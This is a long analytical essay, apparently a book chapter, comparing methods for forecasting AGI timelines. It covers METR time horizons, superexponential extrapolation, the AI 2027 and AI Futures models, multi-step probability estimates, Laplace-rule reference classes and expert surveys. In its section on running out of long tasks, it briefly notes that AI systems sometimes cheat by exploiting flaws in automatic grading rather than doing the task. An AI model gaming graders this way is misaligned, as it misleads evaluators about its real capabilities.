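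Kokotajlo had doubted that the faster pace would last. In 2024 AI companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tasks. He expected growth to fall back towards its old rate once reinforcement learning took up most of the training computation, because companies could then no longer expand it so quickly.

Human completion time is a somewhat unreliable unit. Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out that the times come only from people who succeeded. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and it takes that person an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of these tasks is better at them than almost anyone, but they would still pull its 50% horizon below an hour. Kokotajlo adds that METR seems to have timed more skilled people on the longer tasks, so the unit may not be the same at both ends of the scale. Curve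 fitting can also lower the horizon of a system that has got strictly better. If an AI improves only at short tasks, the best-fitting curve may get steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length. Filan guessed that none of this matters much in practice.

### Running out of long tasks

By 2026 METR had a more serious problem, which was that few of its tasks were long enough for the best systems. Estimating the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50% requires plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. With only a handful, one or two lucky successes can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks are also more expensive to add, since someone has to design a 100-hour task and then pay a skilled person to spend 100 hours on it.

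An AI system may cheat by exploiting a flaw in the automatic grading instead of doing the task, and METR has to decide how to score such attempts. For one model in 2026, METR got three different values for the time horizon depending on that decision.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up on measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody would then be able to tell whether they were growing steadily or shooting upwards. MirrorCode, which METR helped to develop, is a partial replacement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as a test in which AI systems rebuild 25 real programs without seeing the source code or getting human help. However, an existing program gives the AI an unusually precise target, and much software work consists of finding out what the program should do.

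### How a horizon becomes infinite

The formula above holds only if every doubling takes equally long. Lifland expects doublings to get faster, which would make growth superexponential. His main argument is that AI will eventually be better than the best people at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then stay above 50% however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

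Suppose the first doubling takes $T$ months and each one takes a fraction $\alpha$ less time than the last. The first $n$ doublings take

$$T\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = T\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As $n$ increases, $(1-\alpha)^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $T/\alpha$. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total approaches 40 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times before then, so it becomes infinite after 40 months whether it started at an hour or a second.

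This table shows how long a system with a one-hour horizon would take to reach various thresholds, if its first doubling takes four months:

| Required horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 30 months | 22 months |
| One working year | 44 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 70 months | 34 months |
| Infinite | never | 40 months |

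The threshold matters little if growth is superexponential. Raising it from a time horizon of one year to a hundred years delays the forecast by about six months, compared with more than two years under exponential growth. This seems useful because forecasters disagree widely about the threshold. Kokotajlo, for example, wondered whether an automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of one month or a hundred years.

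But the date now depends heavily on $\alpha$, which nobody has measured. The horizon becomes infinite after 80 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, and after 27 months if each takes 15% less. Early data can't narrow the range much. After one year, the horizon has grown eightfold under exponential growth and about tenfold with $\alpha$ at 10%, and METR's measurements are too noisy to show the difference. After two years, the growth is 64-fold in the first case and about 400-fold in the second, but by then the horizon may be too long for METR to measure.

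Lifland chose his value for the parameter largely by intuition. He thinks an AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, because it must already be good at planning and at catching its own mistakes, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many unrelated skills. He estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be without checking what his estimates implied for the parameter. He then picked a value that roughly matched them, while giving some weight to past data.

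He also predicted that as AI gets better at long tasks, its success rate would fall more gently with task length, which means a smaller $k$ in the formula. He said on AXRP that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

The argument from infinity is fairly convincing about where the trend ends up if AI comes to beat people at everything, but it is much weaker evidence about timing. Horizons could double at a steady pace for another ten years and only then speed up. Lifland finds a sudden switch implausible and expects a gradual transition, but this view also rests on intuition.

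### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

The argument about superexponential growth became prominent because of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over coding in early 2027 and become far better than people at every cognitive task within about a year. An accompanying model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a leading company's coding staff would be if every member were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

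Lifland assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took about four and a half months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster thought six weeks would be enough.

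In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. He disputed some of the numbers, but his main complaint was that its authors had barely justified its structure. The superexponential curve goes to infinity on the same date from any starting point, and the 10% that determines this date was a single guess with no range. A reader had tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

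The modellers replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first of those 36 would have taken about sixteen years. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't address the assumed 10%, which still determines the forecast date.

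Titotal also fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's eleven data points. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached a horizon of a few months. The modellers agreed that many curves fit the data. They preferred the superexponential one because of the theoretical arguments, and said that on reflection they should have given it a probability above 45%. In their next model, Lifland doubled his probability to 90%, mainly because he had thought about the question for longer.

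The most damaging discovery was an error in how the model calculated the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. Lifland had put this speed-up at about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The model used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06, as the halfway value. Titotal ran the equation backwards and found that it gave a speed-up of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean to the excess over 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway speed-up is then 1.87, and the speed-up can never fall below 1. This correction alone moved the median date nine months later.

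Other problems were about presentation. The forecasters' preferred version of the model began with a curve fitted to a benchmark of research engineering problems, but the simulation used dates they had entered by hand. They replied that they had adjusted the fitted dates by judgement, admitted that the write-up was unclear, and later dropped this step. A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend also did not come from the model. The forecasters apologised for that and for a separate bug in the graph.

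The modellers paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The critics' corrections, together with a few of the modellers' own, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The modellers still objected to titotal calling the model "bad", arguing that errors of this size are normal in a young field and that 30% is still a serious possibility. That is fair, but the original median was never strong evidence for 2027, since it moved by more than two years after outsiders read the code.

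### The AI Futures Model

The group's replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, still extends METR's trend. As in the old model, the horizon depends on the leading company's effective compute and not simply on the date, but the new model represents the causes of progress in more detail. It uses growth equations like those in the last section, so horizons grow more slowly if investment or hiring slows, and faster if AI speeds up research. An AI also succeeds at a task in the model only if it works at least as efficiently as a person would.

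Suppose that the next doubling of the horizon takes $\tau$ orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that each doubling after it takes $d$ times as much as the last. If $d$ is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after a total of

$$\frac{\tau}{1-d}$$

orders of magnitude. Lifland's median for $d$ is 0.92, which makes the total 12.5 times $\tau$. If the next doubling takes five and a half months and effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, that is a little under six years. With $d$ at 0.96 it is eleven and a half years, with 0.99 it is 46 years, and with 1 it never happens.

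Changing $d$ alone can move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The size of the shift depends on the other settings. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that assuming exponential growth delayed his own date by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also used a four-month doubling time. Someone who set $d$ to 1 on the model's website got 2042.

The model continues past the automated coder. To take over AI research completely, AI also needs what AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The group estimated how fast research taste improves from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. It then asked whether better taste alone, with no extra computation or coding, would make AI research accelerate. In the median case it would not, because each doubling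 of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations each doubling takes less time than the last. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional, in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

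Using median settings and superexponential growth in both models, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divides the five years roughly like this:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Computation and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computation for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
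| New parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this is clearly due to new measurements, which showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from changes the modellers could have made in April 2025. For example, they had left out the computation that experiments need, and a bug caused about half of their overestimate of AI's speed-up before the superhuman coder.

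Titotal wasn't keen to review the new model. He said he wanted some attempt to validate it against data, and that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year while the superexponential prediction had not. A few months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted shorter doubling times, but that doesn't show which curve is right, since a faster exponential and the start of a superexponential look much the same at first.

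### Uplift and revenue instead of horizons

By August 2026, AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in extrapolating horizons. It described two "huge weaknesses" of the method: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. The group added coding uplift and revenue as anchors alongside horizons. Each forecaster now weights the three, and the group gives coding uplift the most weight.

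The simple version of the uplift anchor is the three-number model described earlier, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now $U_0$, an automated coder corresponds to $U^*$, and uplift minus one doubles every $T$ months, then

$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months, which gave a wait of 21 months. The table keeps his 20x and shows how the wait changes with the present uplift and with the shorter doubling time based on Anthropic's staff surveys.

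| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 21 months | 15 months |
| 1.2x | 33 months | 23 months |
| 1.04x | 44 months | 31 months |

The forecast depends on the uplift minus one. An uplift of 2x is less than twice 1.04x, but after subtracting one from each, the first is 25 times the second. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to the present uplift when AI seems to be helping very little, which is also when the uplift is hardest to measure.

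One reader of the August post objected that speeding up human programmers, however large the gain, does not show that AI could do the work without them. AI working alone would produce nothing if even one essential step still required a programmer.

The objection is right about the simple formula. A company would rather keep its AI than its programmers once AI alone gets more done than programmers alone. If the two together are 20 times as productive as the programmers alone, AI needs to produce only a twentieth of their joint output by itself. It can do that easily if it can do every step at least poorly, but not if there is a step it can't do at all. The full model accounts for this by estimating how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, then using the current uplift and how fast it is growing to work out when AI will be able to do even the hardest ones. But those numbers describe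 the tasks that AI is taking over now, so we can't tell from them whether a few of the remaining tasks are much harder.

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters assume that the leading AI company's revenue grows exponentially with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If both trends continued, revenue would grow about 8.6-fold a year, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold growth. As in the simpler revenue extrapolation, they must also guess how much revenue corresponds to the milestone. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in that guess moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

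Predicting revenue from capability instead of from the date lets the forecast change if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. The method still leaves out other reasons for revenue to grow, such as companies using more of their chips to serve customers.

All three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the anchors share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the thresholds.

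### Do benchmarks predict real work?

A forecast of this kind also assumes that an AI with the required score can do the job. So far, high scores have led to less automation than one might expect. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has asked why people still write their own emails, most of which take well under an hour, if AI can do most hour-long tasks. Part of his answer is that real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate. Someone answering an email may need to remember last week's meeting and know which colleague is sensitive about the budget, whereas a benchmark task includes all the information the AI needs.

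In early 2026 Ho tried to hand his own work to AI. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote an article that looked fine at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather have started again. He also asked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and to Epoch AI's website. It got part of the article onto Substack but handled the footnotes badly. Epoch AI reported that Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article like this by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. He gave it a 50% chance of doing the copying job by mid-2028, although the job presumably takes a person only an hour or two.

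Epoch AI then made this into a regular test. In October 2026 it gave six models eleven tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, which included the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

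An AI that meets 65% of the criteria may do far less than 65% of the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the AI has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It would then meet all ten only about 1% of the time, and someone would have to find and fix the mistakes in nearly everything it produced. Usefulness could also rise quickly as the chance of meeting each requirement approaches 100%. At 95% per requirement, the AI would meet all ten 60% of the time.

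Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they tend to base the difficulty on what earlier AI systems could do rather than on what a job requires. Developers also sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. The October newsletter that announced the "not yet" verdict also reported that, within six months, the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe both results as coming from the same autumn and largely the same generation of models. A game with clear rules and a definite winner is much easier to practise than research planning.

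Harder benchmarks don't solve the problem by themselves. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested AI on valuable work in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. AI seems much further from doing skilled work if you look only at that score than if you look only at Epoch AI's 65%. Both scores depend on which tasks the designers picked and how strictly they graded the results.

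This evidence is consistent with a forecast of the automated coder in 2028. That milestone concerns coding, which AI does better than most other work, and Epoch AI's eleven tasks are a small sample from one unusual employer. The evidence matters more for forecasts of AGI, which has to do nearly all cognitive work, including messy tasks.

The forecast date depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant or growing. In the earlier example, a horizon of 14 hours doubles every four months and reaches 2,000 hours in 29 months. If horizons on real work are always a tenth as long as METR's, reaching 2,000 hours takes 42 months. If they also double only every eight months, so the gap grows, it takes seven years.

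Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. Using data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds much shorter horizons than METR's trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. These data are closer to the work that matters than any benchmark is, but they cover only four months. Staff may also give harder jobs to better models, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. To separate changes in the models from changes in the jobs, a company would have to keep giving new models the same set of real tasks, including those that can't be graded automatically.

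## Building a forecast from probabilities of steps and chances per year

Some forecasters estimate the probability of AGI without extending a growth curve. One method is to list everything that has to happen before a deadline, estimate the chance of each item and multiply the chances together. Another is to treat each year of AI research as an attempt that might succeed, and to estimate the yearly chance of success from the record of other ambitious projects.

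### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and get 0.4%. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Both took AI seriously. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

The calculation uses a standard rule of probability:

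$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_{10}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_{10} \mid A_1, \dots, A_9)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each number is the chance of a step if all the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
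| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

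The five technical steps multiply to about 1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay is 38%.

The milestone is demanding. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for about $25 an hour, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. The $25 covers training, robot bodies and running the AI. An AI as intelligent as a person that wrote well-cited scientific papers and advised governments would not count if it needed enormous amounts of computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think such expensive AGI is much more likely by 2043, and they give their full milestone a 41% chance by 2100.

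One reader thought the forecast should be about AI that could cause human extinction, and removed the steps such an AI wouldn't need. Dropping the robot requirement and the $25 limit raises the estimate to about 4%, and also dropping the requirement for growth in chips and power raises it to 9%. The choice of milestone can therefore change the estimate more than twentyfold.

### The evidence behind the steps

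The 60% for algorithms reflects how slowly AI had mastered easier jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, the oldest from 1940, and 27 had already proved too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to outperform radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, but in 2022 the world had a shortage of radiologists.

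The 40% estimate for fast learning comes from the idea that many skills require feedback from the real world, one attempt at a time. An AI chef that adjusts the recipe after every soufflé can't bake a hundred any faster than a human chef. People need 20 to 30 years to learn a complex job, so an AI that learned at the same speed would miss the 2043 deadline even if someone invented it in 2030.

The 16% for cost, the lowest number in the table, depends on an estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain does $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's starting figure. One reason is an experiment in which it took a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. They also argue that a neuron computes whether to fire about 100 times a second, even though it fires only about once a second. At 2023 prices, that much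 computation would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

The cost therefore has to fall by about five orders of magnitude. They expect better chips to cut it by no more than two, and the rest would have to come from AGI needing less computation than a brain.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying many probabilities gives a low answer even when each one is fairly high. Ten steps at 90% each have a 35% chance of all succeeding, and ten at 80% have an 11% chance. A forecaster who says 80% for each step when the right number is 90% makes a modest error each time, but the final answer is too low by a factor of about three. The typical step in the table has a probability of about 58%.

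Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching low probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks splitting almost anything into enough stages can make it look unlikely, even if it later happens. The forecaster may leave out other routes to the same outcome or fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had succeeded.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this charge and conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but thought they had avoided both mistakes. They kept the steps generic, so that AGI would need them whatever algorithm it used. They also adjusted each probability for success at the earlier steps. For example, they thought chip factories would be built much faster in a world close to AGI, but that war and regulation would be more likely there. The bottom half of the table gives the chances of avoiding a delay past 2043,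 not of avoiding the events themselves. They put the chance of a depression within twenty years at about 10%, and the chance of one that delays AGI past 2043 at about 5%.

The rule is sound, and businesses often use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something. They can measure how many people drop out at each stage, and every customer has to go through the checkout. But nobody can measure the probabilities of the ten steps to AGI this way, and some of the steps may not be necessary.

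One critic pointed out that the essay includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck. A race between countries, an expensive early AGI that made scientific breakthroughs, or an economic boom that paid for more research might speed up AGI. If each of these had a 5% chance of putting the world on course for AGI by 2043 when it otherwise wouldn't be, the probability of AGI by then would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. Sanders granted that the essay hadn't given such scenarios explicit probabilities, and that it would be reasonable to do so.

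The critic admitted that good luck might help less than this suggests, since a world that is off course may be decades behind. Still, when a forecast is as low as 0.4%, one omitted route with a 1% chance adds more probability than everything in the table.

Conditioning on earlier steps is also hard. The 30% risk from war comes largely from the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan. But that estimate is conditional on chip production having already grown massively, presumably in other places too. Sanders agreed that they might have stayed too close to the present distribution of factories. If the ten numbers were really separate estimates instead of conditional ones, and the steps tended to succeed together, the joint probability could be as high as 16%, the lowest number in the table.

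Another critic objected that the steps are not separate hurdles, because success at one can make up for weakness at another. For example, very efficient algorithms could make up for slow progress in chips. Suppose AGI depends on five independent scores that follow bell curves. The chance of AGI is one half if only the sum of the scores must be above average, but one in 32 if every score must be.

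Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this. Their cost estimate combines ranges of computing needs and chip prices, and their estimate for chip production also covers a range of needs. But they still multiply the probabilities of the steps at the end, so failure at any step counts as failure overall. Growth models handle such trade-offs better, although their inputs can also depend on one another.

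The same critic noticed that self-driving cars served as evidence for several steps at once. The cars' computers did about $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. If driving takes even 1% of a brain, then on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate driving needs at least $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. The lack of computing power would then be enough to explain the cars' poor performance, which would be little evidence about whether the algorithms were good enough. Sanders called the argument excellent but hesitated to change his estimate, because the cars still couldn't cope with situations such as unmapped roads or a firefighter waving them past a burning car.

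### Which steps have events overtaken?

The essay requires each technical step to be completed for nearly all work, and by late 2026 nobody had done that for any of them. For some computer work, the first three steps look much easier than they did in 2023.

AI writes most of Anthropic's code, so existing algorithms are good enough for most of that task. But in Epoch AI's own tests, no AI model met the standard it expects of an employee, so the algorithms for general work may still be missing. Developers also train models to program in much less time than people take to learn, and every copy of a trained model has the skill from the start. This weakens the case for the 40% estimate, though less for jobs such as managing a company, where useful feedback can take years.

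Coding agents may already cost less than the $25-an-hour limit. If OpenAI's $600 a day per researcher and its 5.7 workdays of agent effort per human workday describe about the same level of use, an hour of agent effort costs around $13. An agent may achieve less in an hour than a person does, and the price may not cover all the costs. But in 2023, $25 bought an hour of computing at about $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, and chips have become only a few times cheaper since. Agents at this price must therefore use at least a thousand times less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to a brain.

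Progress in coding is weak evidence about robots. Whether enough chips can be produced depends on how little computation AGI needs. Suppose an AI worker needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second. If each H100 chip provides $10^{15}$ useful FLOP per second, as the essay assumes, Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100 equivalents, could run 150,000 such workers. Running a billion would take more than 6,000 sites that size. If each worker needed only $10^{13}$ FLOP per second, seven sites would be enough.

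Someone who now treats algorithms, learning and cost as certain, but keeps the other seven probabilities, gets a forecast of about 10%. If AI also needs so little computation that chips are no obstacle, the forecast rises to 23%. The remaining uncertainty is about robots and delays, and a delay will remain possible until 2043.

### A chance of success per year

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates a chance per year without listing any steps. It begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen before. For AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After $n$ failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success in the next year at $1/(n+2)$.

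Researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years between the end of 1956 and the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of $1/66$ for 2021 and 20% by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%.

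Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a first-trial probability based on the history of other projects. His central choice is 1 in 300. He also chooses how strongly failures should change that estimate, by setting a number of "virtual successes". With one virtual success, it is as if someone had watched 300 imaginary attempts before 1956 and seen one succeed. Every real failure then adds one more attempt to the total, so after $n$ failures the chance of success in the next year is

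$$\frac{1}{300 + n}$$

At the end of 2020, $n$ was 64. The chance of failure in 2021 was therefore $363/364$, in 2022 it was $364/365$ if 2021 had failed, and so on for 16 years. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

$$\frac{363}{364} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \dots \times \frac{378}{379} = \frac{363}{379}$$

The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is $1 - 363/379 = 16/379$, or 4.2%. More generally, if the first-trial probability is $1/m$, the chance of success within the next $T$ years is

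$$\frac{T}{m + n + T - 1}$$

The record of failure has little effect on this result, since 64 failures only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The forecast is low mostly because the starting assumption gives AGI an even chance of taking 300 years or more. Anyone who gets less than about 5% by 2036 from this method must have assumed from the outset that AGI would be very hard, because failure up to 2020 can't justify such a low number by itself.

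If 2026 also ends without AGI, $n$ becomes 70 and the chance by 2036 falls to 2.6%, mainly because fewer years remain.

### Choosing the reference class

The first-trial probability depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that seem comparable to AGI. Davidson uses four reference classes. The last column shows the result of the formula above for each first-trial probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
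|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; conservative guess 1/300; optimistic guess 1/50 | 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | 8% |
| Other major technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | 9%; 4% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

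He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he adjusts for having picked them from fields that had succeeded. For technologies that transformed society, he counts only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumes that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly. Without that assumption, two cases in 10,000 years would imply a far lower chance. He also checks the method against the technologies of 2020, because giving every ambitious project good odds would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than have occurred.

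The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant, because building AGI may be nothing like proving a theorem. His reviewers suggested other classes, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Someone who used those classes could defend a quite different number. Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

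The first-trial probability needs more care than any other input, and it is easy to misread. Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's report gives his best guess for it as 4%, but 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. Entering 4% as the first-trial probability would raise that chance to 15%.

### Start dates and units

The start date matters less. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Davidson considered 2000 because computers comparable to the brain, on some estimates, first became affordable around then. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2% if every year counts equally. If each year instead counts in proportion to its technological progress, which was much slower in the Bronze Age than it is now, the period before 1956 is worth only about 139 modern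 years and the chance is 3.1%. The start date matters more if AGI seemed easy at first. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 12% to 19%.

Changing the number of virtual successes has a similarly small effect. Half a virtual success, which makes each failure count for more, gives 3.6%.

The unit of a trial makes a bigger difference. Switching from years to months has almost no effect if the first-trial probability shrinks to match. Davidson also considers measuring trials by research effort, counting one trial each time the total amount of AI research grows by about 4%, as much as a typical field's does in a year. In his preferred source, the number of AI researchers grew by 11% a year, which amounts to nearly three trials annually. If that had been true since 1956, there would have been about 170 failed trials by 2020 and 43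 more by 2036, giving an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which matches his central estimate.

When Davidson defines a trial as a percentage increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, his estimate rises to 15%. For his overall estimate of 8%, he gives 30% of the initial weight to each of the three definitions of a trial and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

His projection for computation turned out to be far too slow. He assumed that spending would not reach $1 billion until 2036. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, a $10 million budget would pass $1 billion in under four years. Faster growth meant more trials per year, which made early success more likely than he calculated. But developers have since carried out many of those trials without producing AGI, and each one now counts as a failure.

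### What each method knows about technology

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use detailed information about neurons, chips and factories, which Davidson deliberately ignores. On his central settings, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, it has about a 4% chance of arriving by the start of 2043, ten times their figure. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI, since Davidson's only has to do cognitive work and needs no robots.

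Davidson also tried versions of his model in which AGI requires several achievements in sequence. The chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simple model's. In these versions the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing, and there might be only one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think they know what is missing and how hard each part is, which explains most of the remaining difference between their much lower number and Davidson's.

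Davidson's method can't represent some reasonable beliefs, for example that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before. It also ignores how capable existing AI systems are. In 2020 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high because those systems were weak, but given the systems of 2026, it probably makes them too low.

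## What expert surveys and forecasting panels offer instead

Every model described so far contains numbers that somebody had to guess. Survey researchers instead ask people to guess when artificial general intelligence will arrive, using whatever evidence and reasoning they like.

Expert surveys predate Cotra's and Davidson's models by decades. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled attendees of a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, which proved correct. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave such machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

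Survey results depend partly on who is surveyed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is achievable, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

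### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can reach from leading machine learning conferences, instead of choosing experts by reputation. It has asked nearly identical questions in four rounds. The first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), covered two conferences, and the last two rounds covered six publication venues. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

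| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, almost two years after researchers answered, so even its newest forecasts predate most of the progress in coding agents.

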